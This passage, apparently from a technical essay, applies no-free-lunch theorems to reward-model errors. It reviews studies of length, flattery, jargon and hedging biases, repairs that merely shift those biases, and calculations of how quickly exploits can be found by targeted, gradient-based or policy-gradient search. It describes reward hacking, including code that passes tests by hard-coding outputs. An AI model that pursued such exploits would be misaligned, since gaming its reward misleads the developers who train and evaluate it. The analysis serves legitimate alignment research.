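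Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable with so few judges. If each judge disagreed with general opinion on a third of the pairs, as in Aouad and colleagues' simulation, a majority of three would still be wrong about 26% of the time, and even a perfect reward model would appear to err that often. But noise can't explain the results for vagueness and jargon, where the four reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

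On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with human choices, which means people mildly disliked the additions. All four reward models were trained on the same set of comparisons. In a sample of that set, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time, so training may have amplified a slight preference in the data into a much stronger one in the scores.

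For list formatting, by contrast, the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs, because people also preferred lists. Most of the models' preference for lists accurately predicted human taste, although it would have looked like a strong bias to a researcher who saw only the scores.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three leading language models as judges, which many researchers would use as a gold reward. The models chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Such a judge hides any error it shares with the reward model and can also create a false pattern. If the judge overrates flattery by one point and the reward model doesn't, the reward model will appear to underrate flattery by one point, and a permutation test will reject invariance even if the reward model's own errors are invariant. Comparing several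 reward models with the same judge doesn't help, because every comparison includes the same judge error. A correlation between the measured error and a feature therefore shows only that the reward model's errors, the judge's errors, or both vary with that feature.

### The same errors in twenty training runs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) provide evidence of agreement across training runs. They trained reward models from four language models on the same 74,508 comparisons, using five random seeds for each. They tested all twenty reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each correct and wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. If style made no difference to the errors, accuracy would be about the same whichever response had the fuller style. The table gives the averages over the five seeds.

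| Starting model | Correct response has the fuller style | Both have the same style | Wrong response has the fuller style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 71.5% | 46.6% |

Accuracy falls by 40 to 45 points from the first column to the last, while the standard deviation between seeds is at most 1.7 points, so seed choice explains almost none of the drop. The drop measures error because the benchmark specifies which response is correct. A model with 27 billion parameters has nearly the same weakness as one with 2 billion. However, all twenty runs used the same comparisons, so the agreement doesn't extend to other training data. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the newer Skywork models, whose developers had selected a much larger set of comparisons, penalized length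 instead.

The size of the effect depends on the subject. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy on mathematics falls from 88.7% to 21.4% when the fuller style moves from the correct response to the wrong one. On requests that a chatbot should refuse, it falls only from 99.1% to 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of these errors in the training data. For each of the 74,508 comparisons, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the reward model's performance on the three groups of test pairs. They then computed new weights that should make a retrained model rely less on style. The new weights correlated at −0.228 with the difference in word count between the preferred and the rejected response, and at −0.131 with the difference in paragraphs. This indicates that comparisons in which the longer response won contribute more than others to the bias,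 although the correlations don't measure the model's scores or errors. Chance can't explain the correlations, since the standard deviation under shuffling is below 0.004, but word count explains only 5% of the variation in the weights.

Numbered lists, bullet points and headings had weaker correlations, between −0.06 and −0.08. These shrank to between −0.02 and +0.01 among the 17,029 comparisons whose responses differed by fewer than 30 words, so the correlations with formatting were mostly due to length. Length can also create a correlation between formatting and reward-model errors. A test can control for this by shuffling errors only among responses to the same prompt that are also similar in length. If formatting still correlates with errors in that test, length can't be the reason.

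### From padded answers to flattering ones

If errors were invariant, knowing where some of them are would not help in choosing among untried inputs. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one language model to obtain high scores from a fixed reward model by any means, and a small detector network to recognize the resulting exploits from the reward model's hidden states. The exploits were overlong summaries, sycophantic answers, and code that passes its tests by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.

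Scores could not separate exploits from genuine responses. Among 1,000 high-scoring responses, half of them exploits, the genuine responses scored 0.91 on average and the exploits 0.89. The detector's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. The experiment is therefore about error, but it only sorts responses into two groups and doesn't measure how large each error is.

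Beigi and colleagues then tested detectors on kinds of exploit absent from the detectors' training data. They report the probability that a detector rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, which is 0.5 for guessing. It averaged 0.82 when detectors were trained and tested on the same kind of exploit, and was 0.75 to 0.77 when they were trained on length and tested on sycophancy, or the reverse. A detector that had seen only padded summaries could thus pick out flattering answers fairly well, so the two kinds of error must share something in the reward model's features.

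The detector may have succeeded partly by learning to recognize the source of the text, since the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits from the attacking language model. But a detector that relied on the source should also have worked on code, and transfer to and from code was weak, with figures of only 0.55 to 0.62. Training on padding and flattery therefore did little to help the detector find exploits in code.

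## What is left after known biases are removed

A defender of invariance can accept the evidence on length, flattery and style and still keep much of the theorem. On this view, these features shift the errors, but if two responses match on all of them, neither is more likely to be overrated. The errors would then be invariant under permutations among matching responses, but not under permutations that swap a long response with a short one. If that is right, once developers correct for the known biases, the errors have little pattern left for a guided search to follow.

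### Shuffling within blocks

To state the claim exactly, we fix a list of features and put two inputs in the same block if they share a prompt and agree on every listed feature. A feature such as length has to be cut into bands, or hardly any two responses would match. Errors are invariant within blocks if their distribution stays the same under every shuffle that keeps each error in its own block:

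p(e) = p(e′) whenever e and e′ have the same histogram in every block

Two untried inputs in the same block have the same chance of a large error, because swapping their errors changes neither the values seen so far nor the probability of the error function. A search method therefore gains nothing by choosing carefully within a block. The theorem doesn't apply to the choice between blocks, because no permitted shuffle moves an error from one block to another.

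In the Mars table, the two long responses have errors of +0.4 and +3.6, and the four short ones have negative errors. If length is the only listed feature, 48 of the 720 ways to assign the errors to the responses remain possible, and in all of them a long response has the +3.6 error. A search for that error takes 1.5 tries on average if it starts with the long responses, 3.5 in random order, and 5.5 if it starts with the short ones.

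Longer lists make the claim weaker. If we also record whether a response accepts that Mars has three moons, only A, C and D still share a block, and six assignments remain. If we then record whether the response declines to answer and whether it corrects the user, only one assignment remains. Each input is then alone in its block, so any distribution of errors meets the condition, including one in which response E always has the largest error.

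With real data, matching on many features quickly leaves a permutation test almost nothing to shuffle. Twenty-three yes-or-no features define about 8.4 million possible blocks. If the features were independent and evenly split, only about six of the 50 million pairs among 10,000 responses would match on all of them, even ignoring the prompts. Anyone defending the invariance claim must also choose a short list of features before looking at the errors, as in a permutation test. If the claim is true, no other feature should help predict which of two responses the reward model overrates once they match on the listed features. Repairs to the reward model can test this prediction.

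### Removing a direction from the hidden state

The correction that Fein and colleagues applied to their five reward models needs no retraining. It starts from the difference between the average hidden states of matched responses with and without a property. Let p be this difference, rescaled to length 1. For any new response, p·h measures how far its hidden state h extends along p. Subtracting that part from h and applying the unchanged reward head, with weights w, gives the corrected score

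r′ = r − (p·h)(w·p)

This is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w·p)p, so one small change to the weights corrects every response. If the errors were fully invariant under permutation, a correction learned from some responses would not systematically reduce the errors of others. Fein and colleagues built the directions from one set of questions and tested them on another, and the correction did reduce the errors there.

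The table gives results before and after correction, in percentage points or percent. The length gap is accuracy with verbose correct answers minus accuracy with concise ones. The hedging penalty is the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, averaged over four benchmarks. The last two columns show, for grade-school mathematics, how often a model that had ranked the right answer first switched to a user's wrong suggestion, and how often a model that had ranked a wrong answer first switched to a user's correct one.

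| Reward model | Length gap | Hedging penalty | Adopts wrong suggestion | Adopts correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 87 → 79 | 61 → 25 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 60 → 42 | 69 → 25 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 25 → 22 | 35 → 27 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 76 → 89 | 96 → 28 |
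| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 51 → 47 | 50 → 29 |

The hedging penalty nearly vanished and the length gap shrank in every model, though only slightly in Skywork's Llama model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. The DeBERTa model then scored about 46% on both concise and verbose answers, so its earlier 84% on verbose ones had come from length. Correcting for the position of an answer cut the DeBERTa model's spread across positions on mathematics from 27.7 to 4.3 points but left Skywork's Llama model unchanged.

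The method worked poorly on flattery. Removing the direction for agreement made the AllenAI model adopt wrong suggestions more often, and made all five models less likely to adopt correct ones. Fein and colleagues traced the problem to the hidden states. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 for verbose and concise answers. If the hidden states barely separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement, removing a single direction cannot eliminate one without affecting the other.

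Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to particular language models' writing styles as resistant, but with less evidence. They report no attempt to correct scores for it. In the classifier test, removing one direction lowered the scores for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, about as low as the scores for length after the same removal.

Flattery still predicts errors after correcting for length, hedging and position, so a list of those three biases is too short. The defender can add flattery, but would have to do the same for the next bias someone finds.

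In a test closer to actual use, Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of 64 solutions by a small language model for each of 807 mathematics questions. Removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. The DeBERTa model's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, but accuracy for the four newer models, whose correlations with length had been tiny to begin with, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points and stayed between 66% and 72%. On some questions none of the 64 solutions may have been right, but the other failures must come from errors that removing the length direction doesn't correct.

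Wang and colleagues instead repaired the training data by reweighting its comparisons, then retrained their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the wrong response had the fuller style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the correct one did. When both had the same style, accuracy was 70.6% before and 69.1% after, so the model still ranks about three in ten pairs wrongly when style can't be the reason. The new weights also made accuracy collapse on harmless requests that only sound dangerous, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small class of training pairs.

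### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues argue that such side effects are typical. In what they call reward bias substitution, developers remove the reward for one feature and the language model can shift to a correlated feature, because training reinforces whatever raises its score.

Their main experiment trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork's Llama reward model, using a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for 600 steps. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

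r(x) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

The experiments used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, each additional 100 tokens subtracted eight points.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it is more confident in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
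| Accuracy on trivia questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and its tendency to give in to users didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused both changes.

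Hedging probably links length and confidence. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" lengthen a response, so a length penalty discourages them. The reward model also discourages them, since it is the one that lost 27 points of accuracy in Fein and colleagues' test when correct answers were hedged. Its errors therefore differ between hedged and direct answers, and matching responses on length alone would not make those errors invariant.

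The experiment doesn't show that accuracy fell because pressure moved elsewhere. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, which could also have lowered accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues set λ by hand instead of estimating how much the reward model overrates length. On Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, this reward model already scored verbose correct answers too low, so the penalty may have introduced a length error instead of removing one. Whatever the cause, the penalty lowered accuracy, and a check on length would have missed this.

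Length and flattery are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Correcting for length could therefore affect flattery, although it had no clear effect in the training experiment.

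### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Developers usually check a repair by scoring a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a bias that was removed from one that was moved, even if the check uses the true reward.

The proof describes a response by three properties, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model's score is

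r = length + confidence + quality

The repair subtracts length from this score. In the test responses, the three properties are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. They also follow standard normal distributions in the starting language model's responses, but there they may be correlated.

Under KL-penalized training with β = 1, a point of weight on length raises average length by 1 and raises the average of any other property by its correlation with length. The repair takes these increases away. Compared with training on the original score, average confidence therefore changes by minus its correlation with length, and so does average quality. Four starting models give four outcomes:

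| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(Lamparth and colleagues use a correlation of +0.5 with confidence in the second and third cases, which makes confidence fall. Their definition counts a change in either direction, but the negative sign better fits answers that hedges make longer.)

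The test responses, scores and true rewards are the same in all four rows, so every measurement on the test set is also the same, including a permutation test with or without blocks. After the repair, the error equals confidence in every row, and a test could detect that. But the test can't show what training will do, which depends on how the properties are correlated in the starting model's responses.

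The argument requires test responses from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them, developers can estimate the outcome by weighting each response by exp(r/β), but the estimate is unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely writes. The sure method is to train one model with the repair and one without, then measure the true reward and the other features in what each writes, though this covers only the features that developers choose to measure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this method separates the four outcomes, a result that follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes.

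Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reports enough to establish success, although the repairs may still have worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve others reported an improvement on optimized responses but didn't measure a stated set of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the true reward on optimized responses.

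A re-test of a length correction shows why the prompt has to be part of the block. Huang and colleagues' 2025 method fits a curve to scores and lengths across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On open-ended requests, this reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, longer ones now scored lower with all four newer reward models, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Some prompts call for longer answers and also receive higher scores, so the pooled curve overstates how much length matters within a prompt. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and its accuracy on mathematics with the AllenAI model fell by 3.6 points after the correction.

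### Patterns that help with both exploitation and repair

If errors were fully invariant, they would be as hard to repair as to exploit. A developer who corrected 1,000 errors among a million responses would learn nothing about where the others were. If errors follow a pattern, a few examples can help locate others, whether to repair them or to exploit them.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such patterns for repair. It trains a language model, the explainer, to describe which behaviors a reward model scores highly. Given two responses to a prompt, the explainer proposes specific behaviors that might have earned one of them the higher score. The method tests each proposal by rewriting both responses, adding the behavior to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The method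 then trains the explainer to prefer proposals that pass.

This feedback helped with all three reward models tested. For one based on Llama 3, 32% of the proposals from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests before this training and 48% did after it, compared with 36% for the much larger GPT-4o. What the explainer learned from some responses therefore carried over to others. By itself, this is evidence about the reward models' scores rather than their errors. Even after training, more than half of the proposals failed at least one test in every setting, so the explanations are far from a complete account of the scores.

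To identify errors from the scores, He and colleagues picked out behaviors that seemed unrelated to answer quality. They inserted these into responses that people had rejected, kept the rewrites that were still worse than the preferred response, and trained the reward model to rank them lower. They report that this reduced reward hacking on benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general ability to judge responses. This suggests that the errors share a pattern, since training on these rewrites also helped with other responses.

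An attacker could use the same list of behaviors to write exploits. The attacker's task is also easier, because one behavior that the repair missed may be enough.

### What an unexplained remainder shows

After any of these repairs, some error remains that the listed features don't explain. This doesn't show that the remaining error is noise, or that the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it, because other features, or the same features used differently, might still explain it.

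Suppose the remaining error is +1 for long flattering responses and short blunt ones, and −1 for long blunt responses and short flattering ones. If the four groups are equally large, the error is uncorrelated with length and with flattery, so subtracting the average effect of each feature would not reduce it. Yet someone who measured one response from each group could predict every other error exactly. Blocks would reveal this pattern because they separate all four combinations, but not a pattern in an unlisted feature. Before Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon, for example, a defender who listed only length, formatting and flattery would have counted the effect of jargon as noise.

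The remaining error could also be invariant for all practical purposes if, as with a cryptographic hash function, it has a pattern that no feasible search could find. We can't distinguish these possibilities from a finite list of failed explanations.

One can look for remaining structure without naming a feature by training two reward models separately on fresh samples of comparisons, subtracting each block's average error, and correlating the remaining errors across the same responses. If errors are invariant within blocks from one training run to the next, this correlation averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 for 10,000 responses in large blocks. A clearly positive correlation would suggest that both models overrate the same responses for a reason not on the list of known biases, though mistakes in a shared gold reward could also produce it.

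## How much faster search becomes when invariance fails

A permutation test on 10,000 responses easily detects a correlation of 0.05 between a feature and a reward model's errors, but a correlation this weak speeds up search only a little. If half of 1,000,000 inputs have the feature, and the errors in each half follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then about 60 of the 100 largest errors are on inputs with the feature. Blind search needs 9,901 tries on average to find one of the 100. A search that starts with the inputs that have the feature needs about 8,200 (500,001/61), which is 17% fewer.

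The no-free-lunch theorem allows advantages this small, since a failure of invariance guarantees only that at least two methods differ on at least one measure. Igel and Toussaint mention a possible "Free Appetizer", and Igel warns in *No Free Lunch Theorems* that the difference between two methods "may be negligible". We need to know more about the errors and the searcher to conclude that guided search is far faster.

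### Simple functions can be hard to search

A reward model's errors can be computed by a program far shorter than a table of their values, which is a very strong reason to reject invariance. Streeter considers inputs of 500 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph, with values of 4 bytes each. A table of all the values would take up about 4 × 10¹²⁰⁵ bits. A program for the errors of an 8-billion-parameter reward model against a 70-billion-parameter gold model only has to run both models and subtract. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs little more than 10¹² bits. If all functions with programs up to that length were equally likely, the theorem would fail by an enormous margin, but its size doesn't tell us how much faster a search could be.

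Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, measured how much a search can gain from simplicity. They assume that a random computer program generates the function, which makes simple functions more probable. If K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f, the probability of f is proportional to

2^(−K(f))

Each extra bit halves the probability, so a function that needs ten more bits than another is about 1,000 times less probable.

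This distribution is not invariant. A needle function has the value 1 at a single input, the needle, and 0 everywhere else. If the needle is at the first input, a program of fixed length describes the function, however many inputs there are. Most other positions among a million inputs take about 20 bits to specify. With enough inputs, some needle functions are therefore much less probable than others, although they all have the same histogram. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter also prove that methods differ in the average number of tries they need to find the maximum, a measure people care about.

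Yet they prove that this average still grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whichever method the searcher uses:

1. Describing a needle function takes a fixed number of bits plus about log₂|X| bits for the needle's position. Its probability is therefore at least c/|X|, for some constant c.
2. There are |X| such functions, so together they have a probability of at least c, however large |X| becomes.
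3. If the needle is equally likely to be at any input, every method needs (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average, because the zeros give no clue to its position.
4. Over all functions, the average is therefore at least c(|X| + 1)/2.

A second proof applies to any method that a computer can run. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and output the one on which it does worst. This function is simple, so its probability never falls below a fixed level as the number of inputs grows.

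Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter caution against relying too heavily on these bounds, because the constants may be tiny. If a method takes 100 bits to describe, its constant in the second proof is roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. For a million inputs, the bound on the average number of tries is then less than one, so it places no practical limit on the search. For the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible responses to a prompt, the bound is about 10⁴⁶⁶⁹ tries, but a method could have this average and still nearly always succeed within 100 tries, because a one in 10³⁰ chance of an almost endless search is enough to raise the average that high. Someone with a limited budget cares more about the chance of success within that budget.

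The bounds also apply to finding the maximum, the single most overrated response, but an attacker is usually satisfied with any exploit. The number of inputs matters much less for finding just any exploit. If one input in 10,000 is an exploit, blind search needs about 10,000 tries whether there are a million inputs or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

A theorem by Droste, Jansen and Wegener, which Igel reviews, shows that a search method can work well on one function and still miss the maximum of a nearly identical one. For any method and any function on 60-bit inputs, we can change about a million of the 10¹⁸ values so that the method has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding the new maximum within a million tries. The construction places this maximum among inputs that the method hardly ever tries. The method still finds nearly everything it found before, so the change matters little to an attacker who needs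 only some exploit, but a developer who wants to know the worst error can't rely on the same search.

### Ties on one measure

Methods can also tie on the measure that matters to the searcher even when the errors are not invariant, because a tie on a particular measure doesn't require the set of functions to be closed under permutation, as Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter report. Griffiths and Orponen (2005) studied this for the highest value found in the first k tries, in *Optimization, block designs and No Free Lunch theorems*.

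A small block design, which is a collection of groups arranged so that every pair of items appears together equally often, gives an example. Take seven inputs and seven equally likely functions, each with the value 1 at three inputs and 0 at the other four. The 1s are at

123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 or 356

Every pair of inputs appears in exactly one of these triples. The set is far from closed under permutation, since there are 35 ways to place three 1s. But trying any two inputs finds a 1 with probability 5/7, the same as if all 35 placements were equally likely, so knowing the pattern doesn't help a search limited to two tries. The choice of inputs starts to matter on the third try. Searching inputs 1, 2 and 3 always finds a 1, while searching 1, 2 and 4 finds one with probability 6/7.

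Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter point out that on a particular measure, all fixed search orders may perform equally well while methods that react to the values they find perform differently. Suppose a million inputs form a circle, and the maximum of 1,000,000 is equally likely to be at any of them. Going clockwise from the maximum, each value is one lower than the last. Any fixed order needs about 500,000 tries on average to reach the maximum. A searcher who knows the rule can work out where the maximum is from the first value and reach it by the second try.

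With a needle function, the maximum is also equally likely to be anywhere, but no method can beat 500,000 tries because, unlike on the circle, the other values don't help locate it. In most real problems, the values give weaker hints than on the circle. Wallace (2021), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, analyses searches that try neighbours of the current input when neighbours tend to have similar values. If the current input is already fairly good and better values become steadily rarer, a random neighbour is more likely to be an improvement than a random input.

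Wallace illustrates how similar neighbours are with a logic problem that has 100 variables and constraints involving three variables each. Changing one variable leaves about 97% of the constraints untouched, so the total satisfied changes little. Changing one word of a response likewise leaves its length, formatting and tone nearly unchanged. But small changes also tend to produce small gains, while a blind search occasionally finds a much larger one. In Wallace's experiments, the benefit of searching among neighbours varied dramatically with how strongly the conditions for it held.

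### Searching a known block

Search speeds up most, and the gain is easiest to calculate, when exploits share a rare feature that the searcher knows about. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are exploits, that 10,000 inputs have the feature, and that the searcher recognizes an exploit on trying it. The errors are invariant under permutations within those 10,000 inputs and within the rest, so the expected-time formula applies to each group separately.

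| Where the exploits are, and what the searcher does | Average tries to the first exploit |
|---|---|
| Anywhere, blind search | 9,901 |
| All 100 in a known block of 10,000 | 99 |
| 50 in a known block of 10,000, 50 elsewhere | 196 |
| All 100 in one of 20 blocks of 10,000, the searcher doesn't know which | about 1,980 |
| All 100 outside the block that the searcher tries first | about 19,800 |

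If all the exploits are in the known block, the search takes about 99 tries (10,001/101), 100 times faster than blind search. If only half are there, it takes about 196 tries (10,001/51) and is about 50 times faster. The speed-up is roughly the block's share of the exploits divided by its share of the inputs, or 50%/1% in the second case. A feature that half of all inputs have can therefore at most double the speed, however strongly it predicts errors.

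A block can be rare even when each feature that defines it is common. If seven independent features each divide the inputs in half, about 7,800 of the million inputs have all seven. If every exploit has all seven features, a search limited to those inputs would take about 77 tries.

A searcher who knows only that the exploits are in one of 20 blocks can pick inputs at random from all 200,000 in those blocks. This takes 200,001/101 (about 1,980) tries on average, a fifth as many as blind search. Searching one block completely before starting the next would be far slower, because the searcher would exhaust an average of nine and a half wrong blocks first, which takes about 95,000 tries.

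Finding the first exploit also identifies the right block, so each further exploit takes 99 tries on average. Finding ten exploits takes about 2,870 tries, compared with about 99,000 for blind search. Learning where errors are therefore helps more when an attacker wants many exploits or a developer wants examples for retraining.

A searcher can't always learn what exploits have in common. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates any response containing one particular string of 20 tokens. Anyone who knows the string can write an exploit immediately. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings. If a partial match doesn't raise the score, a searcher who has only the scores can't approach the right string step by step, as with a needle function.

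### The cost of a wrong guess

In the last row of the table, the searcher wastes 10,000 tries on a block without exploits. Finding an exploit in the remaining 990,000 inputs takes another 9,802 tries on average, so the wrong guess doubles the length of the search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains such results by writing a method's average performance as an inner product, the sum over all functions of each function's probability times the method's performance on it. A method does well on average only if it does well on probable functions.

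*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) calls functions that mislead a search method deceptive. They have the same kinds of structure as functions that suit the method, but that structure leads the search in the wrong direction. An attacker who learned on older reward models that long answers score too high would face this problem with newer ones that penalize length. But guarding against a reversal takes little extra searching. If all the exploits are among either the 10,000 longest responses or the 10,000 shortest, and the attacker doesn't know which, picking at random from both groups finds one in only 198 tries on average.

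Splitting the tries also limits the loss if the exploits turn out not to be in the suspected block. If a searcher spends one try in ten on the block and the rest outside it, the search takes about 990 tries when all the exploits are in the block and about 10,900 when none are. The searcher gives up nine tenths of the possible speed-up, but needs only 10% more tries than blind search if the guess is wrong.

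The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right. If the exploits are either all inside the block or all outside it, searching the whole block first beats blind search on average when the guess has more than about a 50% chance of being right. Spending only one try in ten there breaks even at a 10% chance, so a correlation can be worth testing even when it probably doesn't hold.

### Producing inputs with the feature

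The table counts only the inputs that the searcher scores, and assumes that the searcher can list the members of a block. Suppose the searcher can only draw responses at random and check each one for the feature. One draw in 100 belongs to the block, so scoring 99 members takes about 9,900 draws. Blind search needs about as many, because discarding responses outside the block doesn't make the exploits appear sooner.

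If scoring a response takes much longer than drawing one, the searcher still saves time. With language models, drawing is often the slower step, because the model writes a response one token at a time, while a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response together. The full speed-up therefore requires a way to directly generate responses that have the feature.

The biases that researchers have measured most often are easy to produce on purpose. A prompt can tell a language model to write at length, agree with the user or avoid hedging. Other features are harder to produce. For example, a reward model might overrate responses that cause an unusual internal state in a particular other model. Checking a finished response for this feature takes one run of that other model, but nobody may know how to write such a response. Knowing which features the reward model overrates doesn't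 help best-of-n sampling from an unchanged language model and prompt, because that method can't target any feature.

### Gradients through the reward model

A searcher who has the reward model's weights can compute the score's gradient as well as the score itself. The gradient shows how the score would change if each of the numbers that represent the input changed slightly. As McDermott notes, the theorem doesn't cover methods that use gradients, so it doesn't limit how much gradients can help.

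Before a reward model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the list has 4,096 numbers, so we can think of a token as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The gradient at that point gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. A direction chosen at random is very unlikely to be close to it. In d dimensions, the probability that a random direction is within an angle θ of the gradient, for θ below 90 degrees, is at most

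exp(−d · cos²θ / 2)

In 4,096 dimensions with θ = 60°, cos θ is 1/2, so the bound is e^(−512), or about 10⁻²²². Random sampling would almost certainly never find such a direction.

The figure of 10²²² greatly exaggerates the benefit of gradients for a searcher that can score any point in the space. Half of all random directions lead uphill, and the slope along a random line is on average about 1/80 of the steepest slope. The searcher can also estimate the whole gradient by scoring the starting point and then scoring a slight change to each of the 4,096 numbers, which takes 4,097 scores. Calculating the gradient directly takes roughly as much computation as three scores, so it reduces the computation per step by a factor of more than 1,000.

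Text reduces the benefit further because it is discrete. A small step along the gradient leads to a point that doesn't correspond to any token, so the searcher has to jump to another token, and the slope at the current token may be a poor guide to the score there. The network may also respond very differently once several tokens have changed.

The gradient can still provide a shortlist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response has about 50 million possible one-token changes. One gradient calculation gives a rough prediction for all of them, and the searcher can then score the most promising ones. Suppose 500 of these changes would raise the score substantially. A blind search would need about 99,800 tries to find one. If 50 of the 500 are among the 1,000 changes with the best predictions, searching that shortlist takes about 20 tries, so it is about 5,000 times faster. If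 the predictions are worthless, the shortlist is no better than any other 1,000 changes. The gain is again the shortlist's share of the good changes divided by its share of all changes, and only an experiment on the reward model in question can measure it.

Following the gradient of the score might improve the answer instead of increasing the error, because that gradient is the sum of the gradients of the true reward and the error. Someone looking for exploits therefore has to keep the true reward low, for example by starting from a wrong answer and rejecting any change that corrects it.

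### Gradients that use only scores

Reinforcement learning also counts as gradient-based, but in a different sense. Its gradient shows how to change the weights of the language model that writes the responses. If π(x) is the probability that the language model writes response x, a policy-gradient method estimates the direction that raises the average score from the average of

r(x) · ∇ log π(x)

over a sample of responses. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the language model's weights. The method calculates this part from the language model alone, and needs only the number r(x) from the reward model. It would work just as well if people wrote down the scores by hand.

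For example, suppose a language model has one adjustable weight θ, and answers the question about the moons of Mars with a long response with probability σ(θ). It starts at θ = 0, so long and short responses are equally likely. In a sample of four, it writes the long responses B and E, with scores of 1.9 and 2.1, and the short responses A and C, with scores of 1.4 and −0.4. At θ = 0, the gradient of log π is +0.5 for a long response and −0.5 for a short one. The estimate is

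(0.5 × (1.9 + 2.1) − 0.5 × (1.4 − 0.4)) / 4 = 0.375

Adding this to θ raises the probability of a long response from 50% to 59%. The reward model contributed four scores and nothing else.

Policy-gradient methods therefore fall within the theorem's model, except that they may repeat responses. In real reward models, they can still find large errors faster than blind search, because changing the language model's weights changes the probabilities of many responses at once. After the update in the example, every long response is more probable, including ones the language model has never written. If the reward model overrates long responses, the next sample will probably contain more of them. If the exploits are among the short responses, the same update makes them harder to find.

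## What guided and unguided searches have found

Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-n doesn't use scores to choose what to try next. This makes it the closest common method to blind search, although its responses come from a language model that already tends to produce good answers. If a reward model's errors follow patterns that a search can learn, reinforcement learning should find large errors that best-of-n rarely finds.

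### Gold reward curves for the two methods

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods in 2022. They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that a different formula fitted each method:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

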